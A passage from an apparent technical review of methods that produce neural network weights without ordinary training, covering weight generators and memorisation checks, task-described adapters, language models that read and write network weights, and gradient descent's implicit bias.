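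G.pt, a 2022 system, learned to predict network weights by training on millions of checkpoints (saved sets of weights) from tens of thousands of training runs. It takes a network's current weights and a target loss, and outputs new weights meant to reach that loss. For a small MNIST classifier, it could turn random weights into trained ones in one step. Zeng and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 94.0% for the networks it produced this way, compared with 94.4% for the trained networks in its collection.

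Chijiwa (2023), in *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks*, tried to reuse a single completed run for a network with different starting weights. Copying the old weight changes directly doesn't work well, because the hidden units are in a different order. The method therefore works along the old run in stages:

1. Compute the gradients of the old and new networks on a small batch of data.
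2. Find the reordering of the old network's hidden units that makes its gradients match the new network's as closely as possible.
3. Apply the old run's weight changes to the new network in that order.
4. Move to the next point of the old run and improve the reordering, using the gradients from all points so far.

The transfer takes a few tens of gradient computations. Chijiwa proved that for two-layer ReLU networks with enough hidden units, some reordering of those units makes the two networks' gradients almost equal at the start of training. In modern architectures, the match is weak or may disappear after hundreds of steps. The transferred networks still had useful accuracy before any training of their own, and then trained faster than networks starting from scratch.

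The new starting weights, as well as the recorded weight changes, affected what the final network learned. When the old run began from pre-trained weights that generalised poorly, transferring its weight changes to better pre-trained weights gave a network that generalised better than the original.

### Diffusion models over weights

Diffusion models generate images by learning to turn random noise into pictures, and researchers have applied the same idea to lists of weights. Flow matching is a closely related method. Suppose a trained weight is 0.8 and we draw the random number −0.4. The point halfway between them is 0.2. The generator receives 0.2 and the information that it is halfway, and learns to predict the difference, 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. It does this for all the weights of a network at once, over many trained networks and random draws. To produce a new network, we start from random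 numbers and repeatedly add a small fraction of the predicted difference, which requires no training data and no loss.

A generator can do well at this by copying the networks in its collection. The copies would be as accurate as the originals, so a test of accuracy can't detect the copying.

Zeng and colleagues checked for copying in four systems. Hyper-Representations and G.pt generate image classifiers, and HyperDiffusion generates small networks that each represent a 3D shape, such as an aeroplane. P-diff generates two layers of a classifier for CIFAR-100. For each generated network, Zeng and colleagues found the nearest trained network in the collection, measured by the straight-line distance between the two lists of weights. They compared this distance with the usual distance between a trained network and its nearest neighbour. For the classifiers, they also measured how often the generated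 network and its nearest trained network made the same prediction.

| System | Distance, trained to nearest trained | Distance, generated to nearest trained | Same predictions, two trained | Same predictions, generated and trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyper-Representations | 50.0 | 8.1 | 75.6% | 98.5% |
| G.pt | 3.6 | 2.3 | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| HyperDiffusion | 109.5 | 7.0 | – | – |
| P-diff | 0.3 | 5.4 | 91.4% | 93.5% |

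The first three systems generated networks that were closer to a trained network than trained networks were to one another. When G.pt jumps to a nearly fully trained network on MNIST, it therefore tends to land close to a network in its training data.

P-diff is only an apparent exception, because it was trained on 300 checkpoints from consecutive steps of a single run. Those checkpoints were 6.9 apart on average, whereas networks trained from separate random starts were 46.1 apart. The weights P-diff generated clustered around the average of the checkpoints. Averaging 16 randomly chosen checkpoints produced networks about as accurate and as novel as P-diff's.

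Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the generators were better than adding random noise to trained weights. They measured the overlap between two classifiers' mistakes by dividing the number of test inputs both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. If each makes ten mistakes and they share five, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. At the same overlap with the trained networks, noisy copies were often at least as accurate as the networks from Hyper-Representations and G.pt. HyperDiffusion's shapes were no better than those from noisy copies. P-diff did better than adding noise, but no better than averaging weights.

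Shorter training, smaller or larger generators and added noise did not stop the copying. Adding one reordered copy of each network to HyperDiffusion's training data was meant to teach it that the order of hidden units doesn't matter, but left it unable to produce recognisable shapes. A shortage of data doesn't fully explain the copying, because an image diffusion model trained on 2,749 flower photographs produced new pictures, while HyperDiffusion trained on the same number of networks still copied them.

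### Generators trained on independent networks

In 2026, two groups responded by training generators on networks that had each started from different random weights. *DeepWeightFlow* (Gupta, Biggs and colleagues, 2026) used flow matching, usually on a collection of 100 networks. The generated ResNet-18 classifiers were 93.6% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.5% for the originals, and the method also worked for a language network with 118 million weights. Gupta and colleagues concluded from the overlap in mistakes on MNIST that the generated networks were not just noisy copies of the originals.

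Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*, give reason to doubt that this method would pass a harder test. When they trained it on 10,000 MNIST networks, its accuracy was 10.9%, compared with 72.9% when they first put the hidden units of all the networks into a matching order. On another dataset, they varied the number of training networks. With few networks, the method was accurate only when its outputs were almost identical to the networks it was trained on.

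Piven and colleagues' own generator treats the network as a graph, so reordering the hidden units of its input reorders the output in the same way, and it doesn't have to learn this symmetry from examples. They trained it on 50,000 independent CIFAR-10 classifiers. After matching the units of each generated network to those of the most similar original, they measured how closely the two sets of weights aligned in direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction.

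| CIFAR-10 networks | Accuracy | Similarity to the nearest original |
|---|---|---|
| Independently trained | 79.6% | 0.609 |
| Originals with added noise | 74.8% | 0.995 |
| Generated by Piven and colleagues | 75.3% | 0.630 |

The generated networks were about as different from the originals as the originals were from one another. A combined score measured accuracy, similarity of mistakes and similarity of weights, with 1 meaning a perfect match with independent training. The generated networks scored 0.92, and the best other method scored 0.64. This is good evidence against copying, although the generated networks were about four points less accurate than the trained ones.

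The same approach also worked for network sizes that weren't in the generator's training data. After training on 100,000 networks for 20 tabular-data tasks, the generator produced networks with hidden layers 50% wider than those of the originals. These averaged 82.4% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the trained originals. But Piven and colleagues identified each task to the generator only by a label, so it can't produce a network for a task outside those 20. The networks were also small.

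### Adapters from a task description

Generating a small change to a large model is easier than generating the whole model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a trained table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables:

new weights = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a full update contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the two tables together contain 65,536. Such a set of small tables is called an adapter. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) gives this reduction in size as the reason to generate adapters, because a full update to a large transformer would require billions of output values for every query.

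*Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) generated a different type of adapter for a text model from a description of the task. In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) made this approach work for larger language models. Their hypernetwork takes a written task description and a code for the layer and the part of the layer, and outputs A and B. They tried both training methods described above, training the hypernetwork either to reproduce existing adapters or to lower the loss on the tasks themselves.

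Charakorn and colleagues report that after Text-to-LoRA was trained on nine existing adapters, its reconstructed versions performed as well as the originals on the corresponding tests. Reproducing nine adapters is a form of compression and could be done by memorising them. More interestingly, Text-to-LoRA also wrote useful adapters for tasks outside its training. The version trained on task data got better at this as the number of training tasks grew.

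A hypernetwork can produce a working adapter that doesn't resemble the one training would find. In *Latent Merger*, Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied two systems that turn a document into an adapter, so that a language model can use the document's contents without having it in the prompt. Adapters made by ordinary fine-tuning for different documents pointed in nearly unrelated directions. The generated adapters were much more alike, and each concentrated more of its effect in a few directions.

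### Cohen and Shapira's meta-model

*Can we compress backpropagation into a model?* (Cohen and Shapira, November 2026) reports a broad test of such a system. Its meta-model takes a task description or some examples and outputs a weight update for Qwen3.5-2B, a small open language model. Cohen and Shapira trained the meta-model on thousands of tasks, each paired with an adapter found by gradient descent, and also ran its updates through Qwen during training. Generating a new update takes a few seconds on one small GPU. In weight-space programming, by contrast, a large language model works out the edit by reasoning about the weights.

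Cohen and Shapira wrote a one-paragraph description for each of 75 public benchmarks. They compared the updated Qwen with the original Qwen that had the same paragraph in its prompt. The update raised the score on 59 benchmarks and lowered it on 8, and the remaining 8 changed by no more than a few points. In 44 of the 59 cases, the gain was too large to be a likely result of chance. They also tried putting 47 to 84 examples in the original model's prompt, and having the meta-model write an update from 100 examples. Some of the results were:

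| Benchmark | Description in prompt | Update from description | Examples in prompt | Update from examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 71.5 | 77.0 | 75.6 | 74.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 90.9 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.9 | 82.1 | 82.9 | 81.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 63.3 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 69.2 |
| WinoGrande | 50.5 | 57.4 | 54.6 | 57.5 |
| ComVE | 50.0 | 91.1 | 51.2 | 91.4 |

ComVE tests whether a model can tell which of two sentences goes against common sense, so the original score of 50.0 is no better than guessing. The score also rose sharply on logic puzzles about the order of three objects, from 46.4 to 82.0. On most of the other benchmarks in the table, the update did about as well as a prompt full of examples.

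Cohen and Shapira explain that the meta-model finds tendencies in the base model that interfere with the task, such as favoring one answer option or writing too much, and adjusts the weights to weaken them. This would account for a jump from guessing to 91% without the update having to add any common sense to Qwen. It also fits the failures, since two of the eight losses were on NQ-open and WebQuestions, which ask for facts that a one-paragraph task description can't supply. The other losses were on extracting names in a structured format, SciTail, the ambiguous questions in BBQ, ToxiGen, TruthfulQA and Banking77.

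Cohen and Shapira also compared the meta-model with gradient descent by giving it the same 16 labelled examples that they used to train an adapter. The meta-model's update did better than the adapter on 24 benchmarks and worse on 14, with no clear difference on the other 37. Sixteen examples are very few for gradient descent, whereas the meta-model had already learned from thousands of other tasks, so this result is weak evidence of how it would compare with an adapter trained on a large dataset. Some of the meta-model's training tasks also came from the same datasets as the benchmarks. Cohen and Shapira removed any test questions that appeared in the training data, but the meta-model may still have seen similar ones.

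### The training behind the generator

All of these generators are themselves trained by gradient descent, so the training has moved to an earlier stage. Many also need a large collection of trained weights. Cohen and Shapira needed thousands of trained adapters, and Piven and colleagues trained up to 100,000 networks. *NeuroGen* (2025) fine-tunes a language model on checkpoints from ordinary training before having it output the weights of small classifiers. A hypernetwork that learns from the task loss doesn't need such a collection, but it must still be trained by gradient descent.

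Predicting weights can still save computation. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* describes the aim as doing the training computation once and spreading it over later uses. If training a generator takes as much computation as 5,000 fine-tuning runs, the generator starts to save computation after about 5,000 new tasks, provided that its adapters are good enough. It saves none if it is needed for only one new task unlike any before it.

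Piven and colleagues define their target as the range of networks that a given training procedure produces from random starts. A generator that reproduced this range perfectly would have the same implicit bias as that procedure, and a different optimiser would require a new collection of trained networks.

As of 2026, weight generation has reached its largest scale with adapters. Wang and colleagues cite HY-WU, which uses a generator with 8.11 billion weights to produce adapters of 0.72 billion weights for a model with 80 billion. They say generated complete networks currently range from about 10 to 200 million weights and are mostly for image recognition. The upper end comes from RPG, whose generated ImageNet classifier came within a few tenths of a percentage point of a trained one's accuracy. But *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (Falk, Schürholt and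 colleagues, 2025) reports that RPG, like P-diff, requires checkpoints from the training of a single model, so its accuracy alone doesn't show that it can produce a new solution. Nobody has yet generated all the weights of a frontier language model.

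## Can a person or a language model write the weights directly?

Every weight generator in the last section was trained by gradient descent. Someone who knows the rule a network should follow can instead work out the weights from it, as Gromov did for modular addition. In late 2026, researchers reported that large language models can do this too.

### Networks built from a rule

*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of writing weights directly back to McCulloch and Pitts, who set every connection of small networks by hand to compute logical functions. For example, a unit with two inputs might output 1 when its weighted sum reaches a threshold. If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 2, the unit computes "A and B". Lowering the threshold to 1 gives "A or B".

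RASP (2021) is a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can compute, and Tracr (2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiled network needs no training data and generalises as well as the program does, but a person has to write the program first.

Some weights are easy to write and hard to learn. In the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of live and dead cells, a cell is alive in the next round if it now has three live neighbours, or if it is alive and has two. Let s be twice the number of live neighbours, plus 1 if the cell itself is alive. The cell will then be alive exactly when s is 5, 6 or 7, and four ReLU units can compute this:

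next state = max(0, s − 4) − max(0, s − 5) − max(0, s − 7) + max(0, s − 8)

For s = 6 the result is 2 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for s = 8 it is 4 − 3 − 1 + 0 = 0. Yet *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Springer and Kenyon in which networks of the smallest sufficient size rarely learned the game.

### Weight-space programming

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (2 November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported that GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, can read, repair and write the weights of other networks. They did not let Astra run a training loop, so it had to work out what each part of a network computes, or should compute, and set the weights accordingly. They called this weight-space programming.

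Their post describes eight experiments, in which Astra received very different amounts of help. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, found that Astra worked directly from a network's raw numbers in only three, all on networks with at most 172,000 weights. For every larger network, it wrote Python programs to analyse or change the weights. In the table, a "policy" is a network that chooses actions in a game or simulation.

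| Task | Weights in the network | Help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a policy plays | 17,000 | None | 4 of 4 correct |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | None | 3 of 3 correct |
| Name the language a text model learned | 7.2 million | Python | 6 of 6 attempts correct |
| Pick the more flattering of two chat models | 270 million | Python | 0 of 4 attempts correct |
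| Repair a policy that fails to drive a car over a ramp | 172,000 | One recorded failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Write policies for three simple video games | 20,000 | Rules and source code | Beat trained policies on all three |
| Write a player for 9×9 Go | 1.5 million | Python, up to 50 batches of games | Beat trained players |
| Improve a language model at mathematics | 800 million | Python, up to 50 batches of problems | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

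The trained policies came from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that uses gradient descent to make rewarded actions more likely. In the game Breakout, Astra's network averaged 517.4 points, while the PPO network scored 15.8 after 100 million steps of play and 25.3 after 500 million. In the other two games, Seaquest and Asterix, the written networks beat the PPO networks trained for 100 million steps but not those trained for 500 million.

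Astra's Breakout network computes where the ball will land and moves the paddle there. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) therefore describes the achievement as turning a hand-designed algorithm into working weights, and notes that Takehi and colleagues never tested the same algorithm as ordinary code. Maier adds that each game and each Go budget produced only one network. In the mathematics experiment, the score was 14.1% with 25 batches of practice problems and 48.1% with 50. Each budget had only one run, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to chance.

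Other groups soon applied the method to robotics, quantum circuits and medical imaging, according to *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026). *WeightBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 42 tasks that include reading, fixing, writing and compressing weights.

### Reading weights and guessing from experience

Repairing a network usually requires some idea of what it computes. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated Takehi and colleagues' experiments with a different language model, Claude Opus 5.5, mostly on newly trained networks. Takehi and colleagues had given no grading rules or controls, and most of their tests had one to four attempts. Kundu wrote the grading rules in advance, usually ran three to five attempts per network, and included untrained networks to see whether Claude would invent a purpose for them.

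Claude correctly called all ten untrained networks untrained. It named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts and identified three of the four games at least once. But when asked about training data, it mostly gave common answers. It answered "English" in all 15 runs on small text models, although one model was trained on Python code and another on romanised Japanese.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found the same behavior with image classifiers. Claude examined a network trained on CIFAR-10 and noticed that the output weights fall into two groups, which correspond to vehicles and animals. Ahmed then renumbered the network's outputs. Claude still found the two groups through correct arithmetic on the last layer, but it filled in the class names from memory, in the dataset's usual order, so every pair of classes it interpreted was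 wrong.

Takehi and colleagues' game test also contained hints. Goedecke (2026) points out in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that the network's inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and that each input corresponded to a position on the board. Three lines of Python turn the first-layer weights into a heat map from which a person could probably recognise at least three of the four games.

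Repairing and writing networks worked better in Kundu's tests. One edit raised a policy's success rate at driving a car up a hill from 0% to 100%, and another raised a lunar lander's from 0% to 85.6%, each over 1,024 attempts. On four of five tasks, networks that Claude wrote without feedback beat networks trained with PPO for 100,000 steps. Kundu observed that all these repaired and written networks implement controllers known from textbooks.

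### The edit that stopped a loop

The mathematics result attracted the most attention because it involved a real language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. This small model writes out its reasoning before answering and often gets stuck repeating the same lines. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

Astra first confirmed that looping was the problem. It wrote short texts with and without repetition, and used the differences in Qwen's internal activity to find a direction associated with looping. It then subtracted this direction from 64 columns of output weights in each of two layers. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit changed 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. After the edit, only 33% of answers reached the token limit.

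According to *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), this edit is equivalent to activation steering, an existing technique that pushes a network's internal activity along a chosen direction while it runs. Astra had spent about eight hours on the edit. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) got the same effect with a couple of linear programs that took about a minute each and changed an eighth as many weights.

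In Kundu's replication, Claude raised Qwen's score from 6.7% to 51.4% with 10 batches of practice problems and to 58.1% with 50. Its edits were in a different place. A language model gives every possible next token a score and samples from the resulting probabilities. Claude shrank all the scores, which makes the choice of token more random. For example, if two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first is 7.4 times as likely as the second, and halving both scores reduces that to 2.7 times. Claude also adjusted the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning.

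Kundu tested the shrinking by itself. It accounted for about a third of the improvement in mathematics and nearly all of the improvement on IFEval, a test of following instructions. So two edits to different weights gave similar scores, and neither added any mathematics. On Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, neither Astra nor Claude achieved a meaningful gain. Almost everything the edited Qwen can do still comes from its original training.

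### Known algorithms as weights

Mehta and colleagues had Claude models set all the weights of transformers by writing code. Each model writes the code, sees the network's accuracy on 200 examples and revises the code. It goes through 30 to 50 of these rounds. The rules forbid any kind of training or fitting, and a second agent checks every saved network for violations.

On 13 algorithmic tasks, such as multiplication, sorting and converting dates, all 26 runs with Claude Opus 5.5 reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 hidden examples. The networks often implement a known algorithm. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers A and B, for example, the network repeatedly replaces them with |A − B| and the smaller of A and B. Starting from 12 and 8, this gives

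(12, 8) → (4, 8) → (4, 4) → (0, 4) → (4, 0)

and the answer is 4. Three ReLU units are enough for each step. If they compute max(0, A − B), max(0, B − A) and max(0, A), then the first two add up to |A − B|, and the third minus the first is the smaller number.

Once the networks worked, the agent also shrank them from about 3,400 weights to about 200 on average. Mehta and colleagues then had a language model describe each finished network in at most 200 words and gave the description to a fresh session, which rebuilt the network. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks were again 100% accurate on the hidden examples.

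That doesn't make them correct for every input. The test for greatest common divisors uses numbers with up to three digits, and the network repeats its step 1,000 times. The same procedure would need about 5,000 steps for 5,000 and 1, which is more than the network runs.

An agent can also add an algorithm to an existing language model. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had Claude write addition into two small Qwen models as extra units that stay inactive on unrelated text. Claude could run the model only on numbers of up to 12 digits, but all ten resulting models were 100% accurate on a hidden test at every length up to 30 digits. For comparison, Rivadeneira Quintero trained a LoRA adapter for the larger model on 25,600 examples with up to 12 digits. The adapter was right 91.5% of the time within that range, 13% of the time for 13 to 20 digits, and never for longer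 numbers.

Even the written addition can give a wrong answer when a carry must pass through a long run of columns that each add up to 9. In 444,445 + 555,555, for example, the carry from the last digits must pass through five such columns. A run of five to eight can cause an error, depending on the model. Random numbers rarely produce a run that long, so the hidden test didn't reveal the problem.

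Takehi and colleagues had suggested that an edit can remove an obstacle but can't add an ability the model lacks. Exact arithmetic is a narrow counterexample. The agent also wrote multiplication for numbers of up to 20 digits, but for that task it had a manual of designs that had worked in earlier sessions. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) covers an intermediate case, in which an editor receives sixteen examples and writes into the weights what the model could otherwise learn from its prompt.

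### Written and learned weights in one network

Lehmann made the most direct comparison of writing and training, by setting the same network's weights both ways. The tests used 20 unpublished games, so the language models couldn't recall solutions from the internet. Each game is played on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and involves a task such as finding a way through a maze, matching objects or acting at the right moment.

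Every game has 6 to 12 levels and ten renderings. The renderings share the same rules but differ in colours, object shapes and sometimes board orientation. Lehmann withheld five of the ten renderings and about half the levels, always including the last level.

The network has 57,289 weights. It detects local patterns, compares cells in the same row or column, and has a small memory of earlier steps. One block of weights runs 128 times per step so that information can spread from cell to cell, for instance to measure distances through a maze.

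To produce the written weights, a language model received the game's source code, but not the hidden levels or any solver. It had to return code that constructs the weights by design, with no training, search or simulation of the game. It could revise its answer up to three times after seeing how the network did on the visible levels.

For the learned weights, gradient descent trained the network on the visible levels. In one version the network imitated a planner that always finds a shortest solution, and in another it imitated a Python program that a language model had written for the game. A third version used PPO. The success rates, with Astra as the writer, were:

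| Source of the weights | Visible levels | Hidden levels | Visible levels in hidden renderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-6 Astra | 80% | 56% | 78% |
| Trained to imitate the planner | 95% | 11% | 13% |
| Trained to imitate a Python program | 92% | 10% | 15% |
| Trained with PPO | 47% | 8% | 12% |

The written weights fit the visible levels less well than the two imitating networks but did far better on the hidden ones. When Lehmann included the hidden levels in the training data, the trained network solved 90% of them, so the network can hold a better solution than the two imitating networks had learned.

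However, the writers had information that training lacked. The source code contains the full rules and the drawing code for five renderings. Training used only 15 to 30 starting positions per game and the positions that followed from them. Lehmann therefore calls the result a comparison of access to information, not a test of learning as such. An attempt to narrow the difference by adding recoloured and reflected boards to the training data failed, because the network then solved only about 20% of even the visible starting positions.

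The difference between the written and trained weights is clearer across renderings. On levels it had trained on, the network that imitated the planner dropped from 92% to 13% when only the rendering changed. Astra's weights lost one point, and those of the three other leading writers lost at most eight. Even the network trained on every level and all ten renderings fell from 90% to 26% when Lehmann swapped the colours.

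Lehmann found a reason in the first layer. In the written networks, most of the channels that read colour treat many colours alike, so they can find an object whatever its colour. In the learned networks, every channel has a different filter for each of the 16 colours. Both kinds of first layer can fit the visible levels, so training on those levels did not require the network to ignore colour, but a writer who has read the source code knows that the colours change.

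### Programs in network form

The same language models did much better when they could write ordinary programs. Python programs by the four leading models solved 97–100% of the hidden levels, compared with 33–56% for their networks. The networks solved 89% of levels in easy games, 40% in medium ones, 27% in hard ones and none in the single very hard game, while the programs solved at least 96% at every difficulty.

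The main difficulty seems to be turning an understanding of the game into a network. On first attempts, whenever a writer's network solved at least half of a game's hidden levels, the same writer's program did too, but many programs did well where the network didn't. Much of the problem was the fixed architecture. When Lehmann let the writers design their own networks, the leading four reached 68–90%.

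These networks look different from trained ones. In the writers' own designs, 93% of the weights are zero, and most of the others are 1, −1, another small whole number or a power of two. The networks compute "not x" as 1 − min(max(0, x), 1) and "x and y" as a product, much as McCulloch and Pitts built logic from threshold units. Lehmann calls them programs in network form. He found the same pattern in Mehta and colleagues' language networks, where 99% of the weights are zero.

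Using networks improved neither speed nor accuracy. Python programs with similar limits on loops and computation solved 91% of the hidden levels, compared with 79% for the self-designed networks. A typical unrestricted program took 0.8 milliseconds per step, while a typical network took 5 to 24 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

### Training written weights further

One possible advantage of a network over a program is that gradient descent can improve it, so someone could write a rough solution and let training refine it. When Lehmann tried this with PPO on six games, success on hidden levels fell from 50% to 1%.

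Most of the damage had occurred by the first saved checkpoint. To find out why, Lehmann added random noise to 18 written networks that solved 51% of the hidden levels. Noise of one ten-millionth of the weights' typical size reduced this to 31%, and noise of one ten-thousandth reduced it to 5%. By its first checkpoint, PPO had changed the weights by about one ten-thousandth, which left 4% of the levels solved. A random change of the same size left 6% solved. The main problem is therefore that the written networks lose most of their performance after a change this small, whether or not the gradient points in a useful direction.

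Part of the weakness comes from the many weights that are zero. When the smallest noise was added to the nonzero weights alone, success fell only to 45%. A zero weight in a written network often means that one quantity must not influence another at all, and nothing in training keeps such a weight at zero.

Lehmann next asked for weights that could withstand noise. Astra and another OpenAI model produced networks that tolerated about 10,000 times as much noise, but PPO's first update on these networks was 10 to 100 times larger and again removed most of their success. Plain SGD with small steps did less harm, leaving success at 22–25%. Even before training, the written networks worked on only three or four of the six games. Lehmann also warns that these games are a poor test of combining writing with PPO, because each level ends only in success or failure. Tasks with more frequent rewards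 would be better.

Training the writers' architectures from scratch worked no better. The networks Astra designed solved 89% of the hidden levels with Astra's weights, but only 1% after Lehmann replaced those weights with ordinary random ones and trained the networks. Many had no gradient at the start, just as the one-unit ReLU network has none on an example to which its unit doesn't respond, and others diverged. As with the Game of Life, gradient descent may have trouble finding a solution even when the network can represent it.

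A model can combine written and trained parts if training doesn't change the written part. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim had a language model write a program that fills large tables with statistics from 31.8 billion tokens of text. These tables make up over 97% of the finished model's stored data. Gradient descent then trained a transformer with 103 million weights that reads the tables but can't change them. The combined model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, was 46.4, compared with 52.1 for a model with the same number of trained weights but no tables.

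### Tasks without a known rule

In arithmetic and in Lehmann's games, the written weights generalise because the writer knows the rule and the rule holds for new inputs. Nobody knows a complete rule for recognising handwriting or judging the tone of a sentence, so the writer has to approximate one, and the results are weaker.

Mehta and colleagues tried four language tasks. On three of them, the written networks scored well above a baseline that always gives the most common answer, but they scored below it on the fourth, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. Their best network for judging whether film reviews are positive detects 1,515 hand-written word patterns and reverses the positive ones that follow a word such as "not". The language networks needed about 190,000 weights, roughly a thousand times as many as the algorithmic ones.

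In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.2 to set all 5,994 weights of a small convolutional network for classifying handwritten MNIST digits. Claude had 50 attempts. After each, it received the loss, the accuracy and a table of which digits the network had confused, all measured on 10,000 training images. In three runs, the final networks classified 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% of the test images correctly.

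The first network in the best run used line detectors and hand-drawn templates of the digits, and reached 71% accuracy. Claude later added detectors for features such as corners and loops. It also used 22 of the 50 attempts to take measurements, and rebuilt the classifier from the results. Data therefore shaped these weights, though much less efficiently than in training. The final network was about as accurate as one trained with Adam for 50 gradient steps. The 2016 minimum-norm solution for MNIST took one linear solve and got 98.8% of the test digits right.

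In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) used school science questions with four possible answers, so guessing gets 25% right on average. They gave each of three language models ten example questions and let it design its own network. All three chose a table of written facts, such as "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly", and a fixed procedure to search for the facts that best link the question to each answer.

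| Method | Labelled questions used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer transformer, trained from scratch | 3,358 | 29.8% |
| Two-layer transformer, written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 36.1% |
| Table of facts, written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 50.8% |
| The same after four rounds of revision | 10 | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, already trained on text, then fine-tuned | 3,358 | 82.1% |

The written networks beat training from scratch because a network can learn very little science from the questions alone, whereas Claude could supply thousands of facts. Claude had learned those facts through gradient descent on large amounts of text. Qwen, a far smaller model, had also learned this way, and it still answered many more questions correctly than the table did. Much of what a language model learns from text may be hard to write down as separate facts and rules, even for another language model.

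## How does the training route choose among solutions that fit equally well?

Someone who writes weights from a known rule also decides what the network does on new inputs. With gradient descent, the network's behavior on new inputs depends on the method's implicit bias, which in turn depends on the starting weights, the step size and the noise in the steps. Researchers have worked out this bias exactly for several simple models.

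The two-weight model from the first section had one training example, which required w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Gradient descent from zero ended at (1, 2). Storing the weights in a different form is enough to change that result, even though the model can still represent the same functions.

### The same model with squared weights

Suppose each weight is u² − v², and u and v start at the same positive number a. Each weight then starts at zero, whatever a is. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) studies this model because it shares important behaviour with two-layer networks and is simple enough to solve.

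Let r be the amount by which the output is too low, and let x be the input feature that the weight multiplies. If the loss is half the squared error and the steps are infinitely small, u and v change at the rates

du/dt = 2rxu and dv/dt = −2rxv

The product uv therefore changes at the rate u × (−2rxv) + v × (2rxu) = 0, so it stays at its starting value, a², throughout training. Whenever u grows by some factor, v shrinks by the same factor.

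The input is (1, 2), so the second weight's u always has twice the percentage growth of the first weight's. If training multiplies the first u² by a factor s in total, it multiplies the second by s². The final weights are

w₁ = a²(s − 1/s) and w₂ = a²(s² − 1/s²)

They have to fit the training example, which leaves one equation with one unknown:

a²(s − 1/s) + 2a²(s² − 1/s²) = 5

Solving it for four different starts gives:

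| Start a | Growth factor s | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.005 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 1.564 | 0.925 | 2.038 |
| 0.1 | 15.56 | 0.155 | 2.422 |
| 0.01 | 157.9 | 0.016 | 2.492 |

All four models fit the training example with zero loss. On the new input (1, 0), the first outputs 1 and the last outputs 0.016.

When u and v start large, they need to change by only a fraction of a percent or so, so the gradients stay almost constant, as they do in very wide networks, and training ends at the minimum-norm solution. When they start small, u has to grow many times over. The second weight grows faster and supplies nearly all of the output before the first contributes noticeably.

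### Replacing the route with a penalty

Woodworth and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If training with infinitely small steps reaches an exact fit, it ends at the interpolating solution with the smallest value of

Q = a² × Σ q(wᵢ/a²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z × arcsinh(z/2)

Here arcsinh(t) is the natural logarithm of t + √(t² + 1). In the example, the slope of Q with respect to each weight is arcsinh(wᵢ/2a²), which at the final weights equals ln s for w₁ and 2 ln s for w₂. Moving along the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 lowers w₁ by 2 for every 1 it adds to w₂, so the two effects on Q cancel, as they must at a minimum.

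When a is large, Q is nearly proportional to the sum of squared weights. As a shrinks towards zero, Q becomes proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the limit, training ends at (0, 2.5), where that sum is 2.5, compared with 3 at (1, 2) and 5 at (5, 0).

The starting weights therefore affect the result. However, the penalty depends on them only through a single number, so a solver can minimise it directly over all exact fits instead of training the network. In the limit of small a, this minimisation is a linear program, which usually has no closed-form solution but can be solved quickly with standard methods. Dependence on the training route therefore does not rule out a shortcut, as long as someone can describe the bias that the route produces.

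The choice of penalty can decide whether a model generalises. Woodworth and colleagues consider data with d features, of which only k affect the answer. If the initial weights are small, the number of examples the model needs to generalise grows like k × log d. If they are large, the model still fits the training data perfectly, but the number of examples it needs to generalise is proportional to d.

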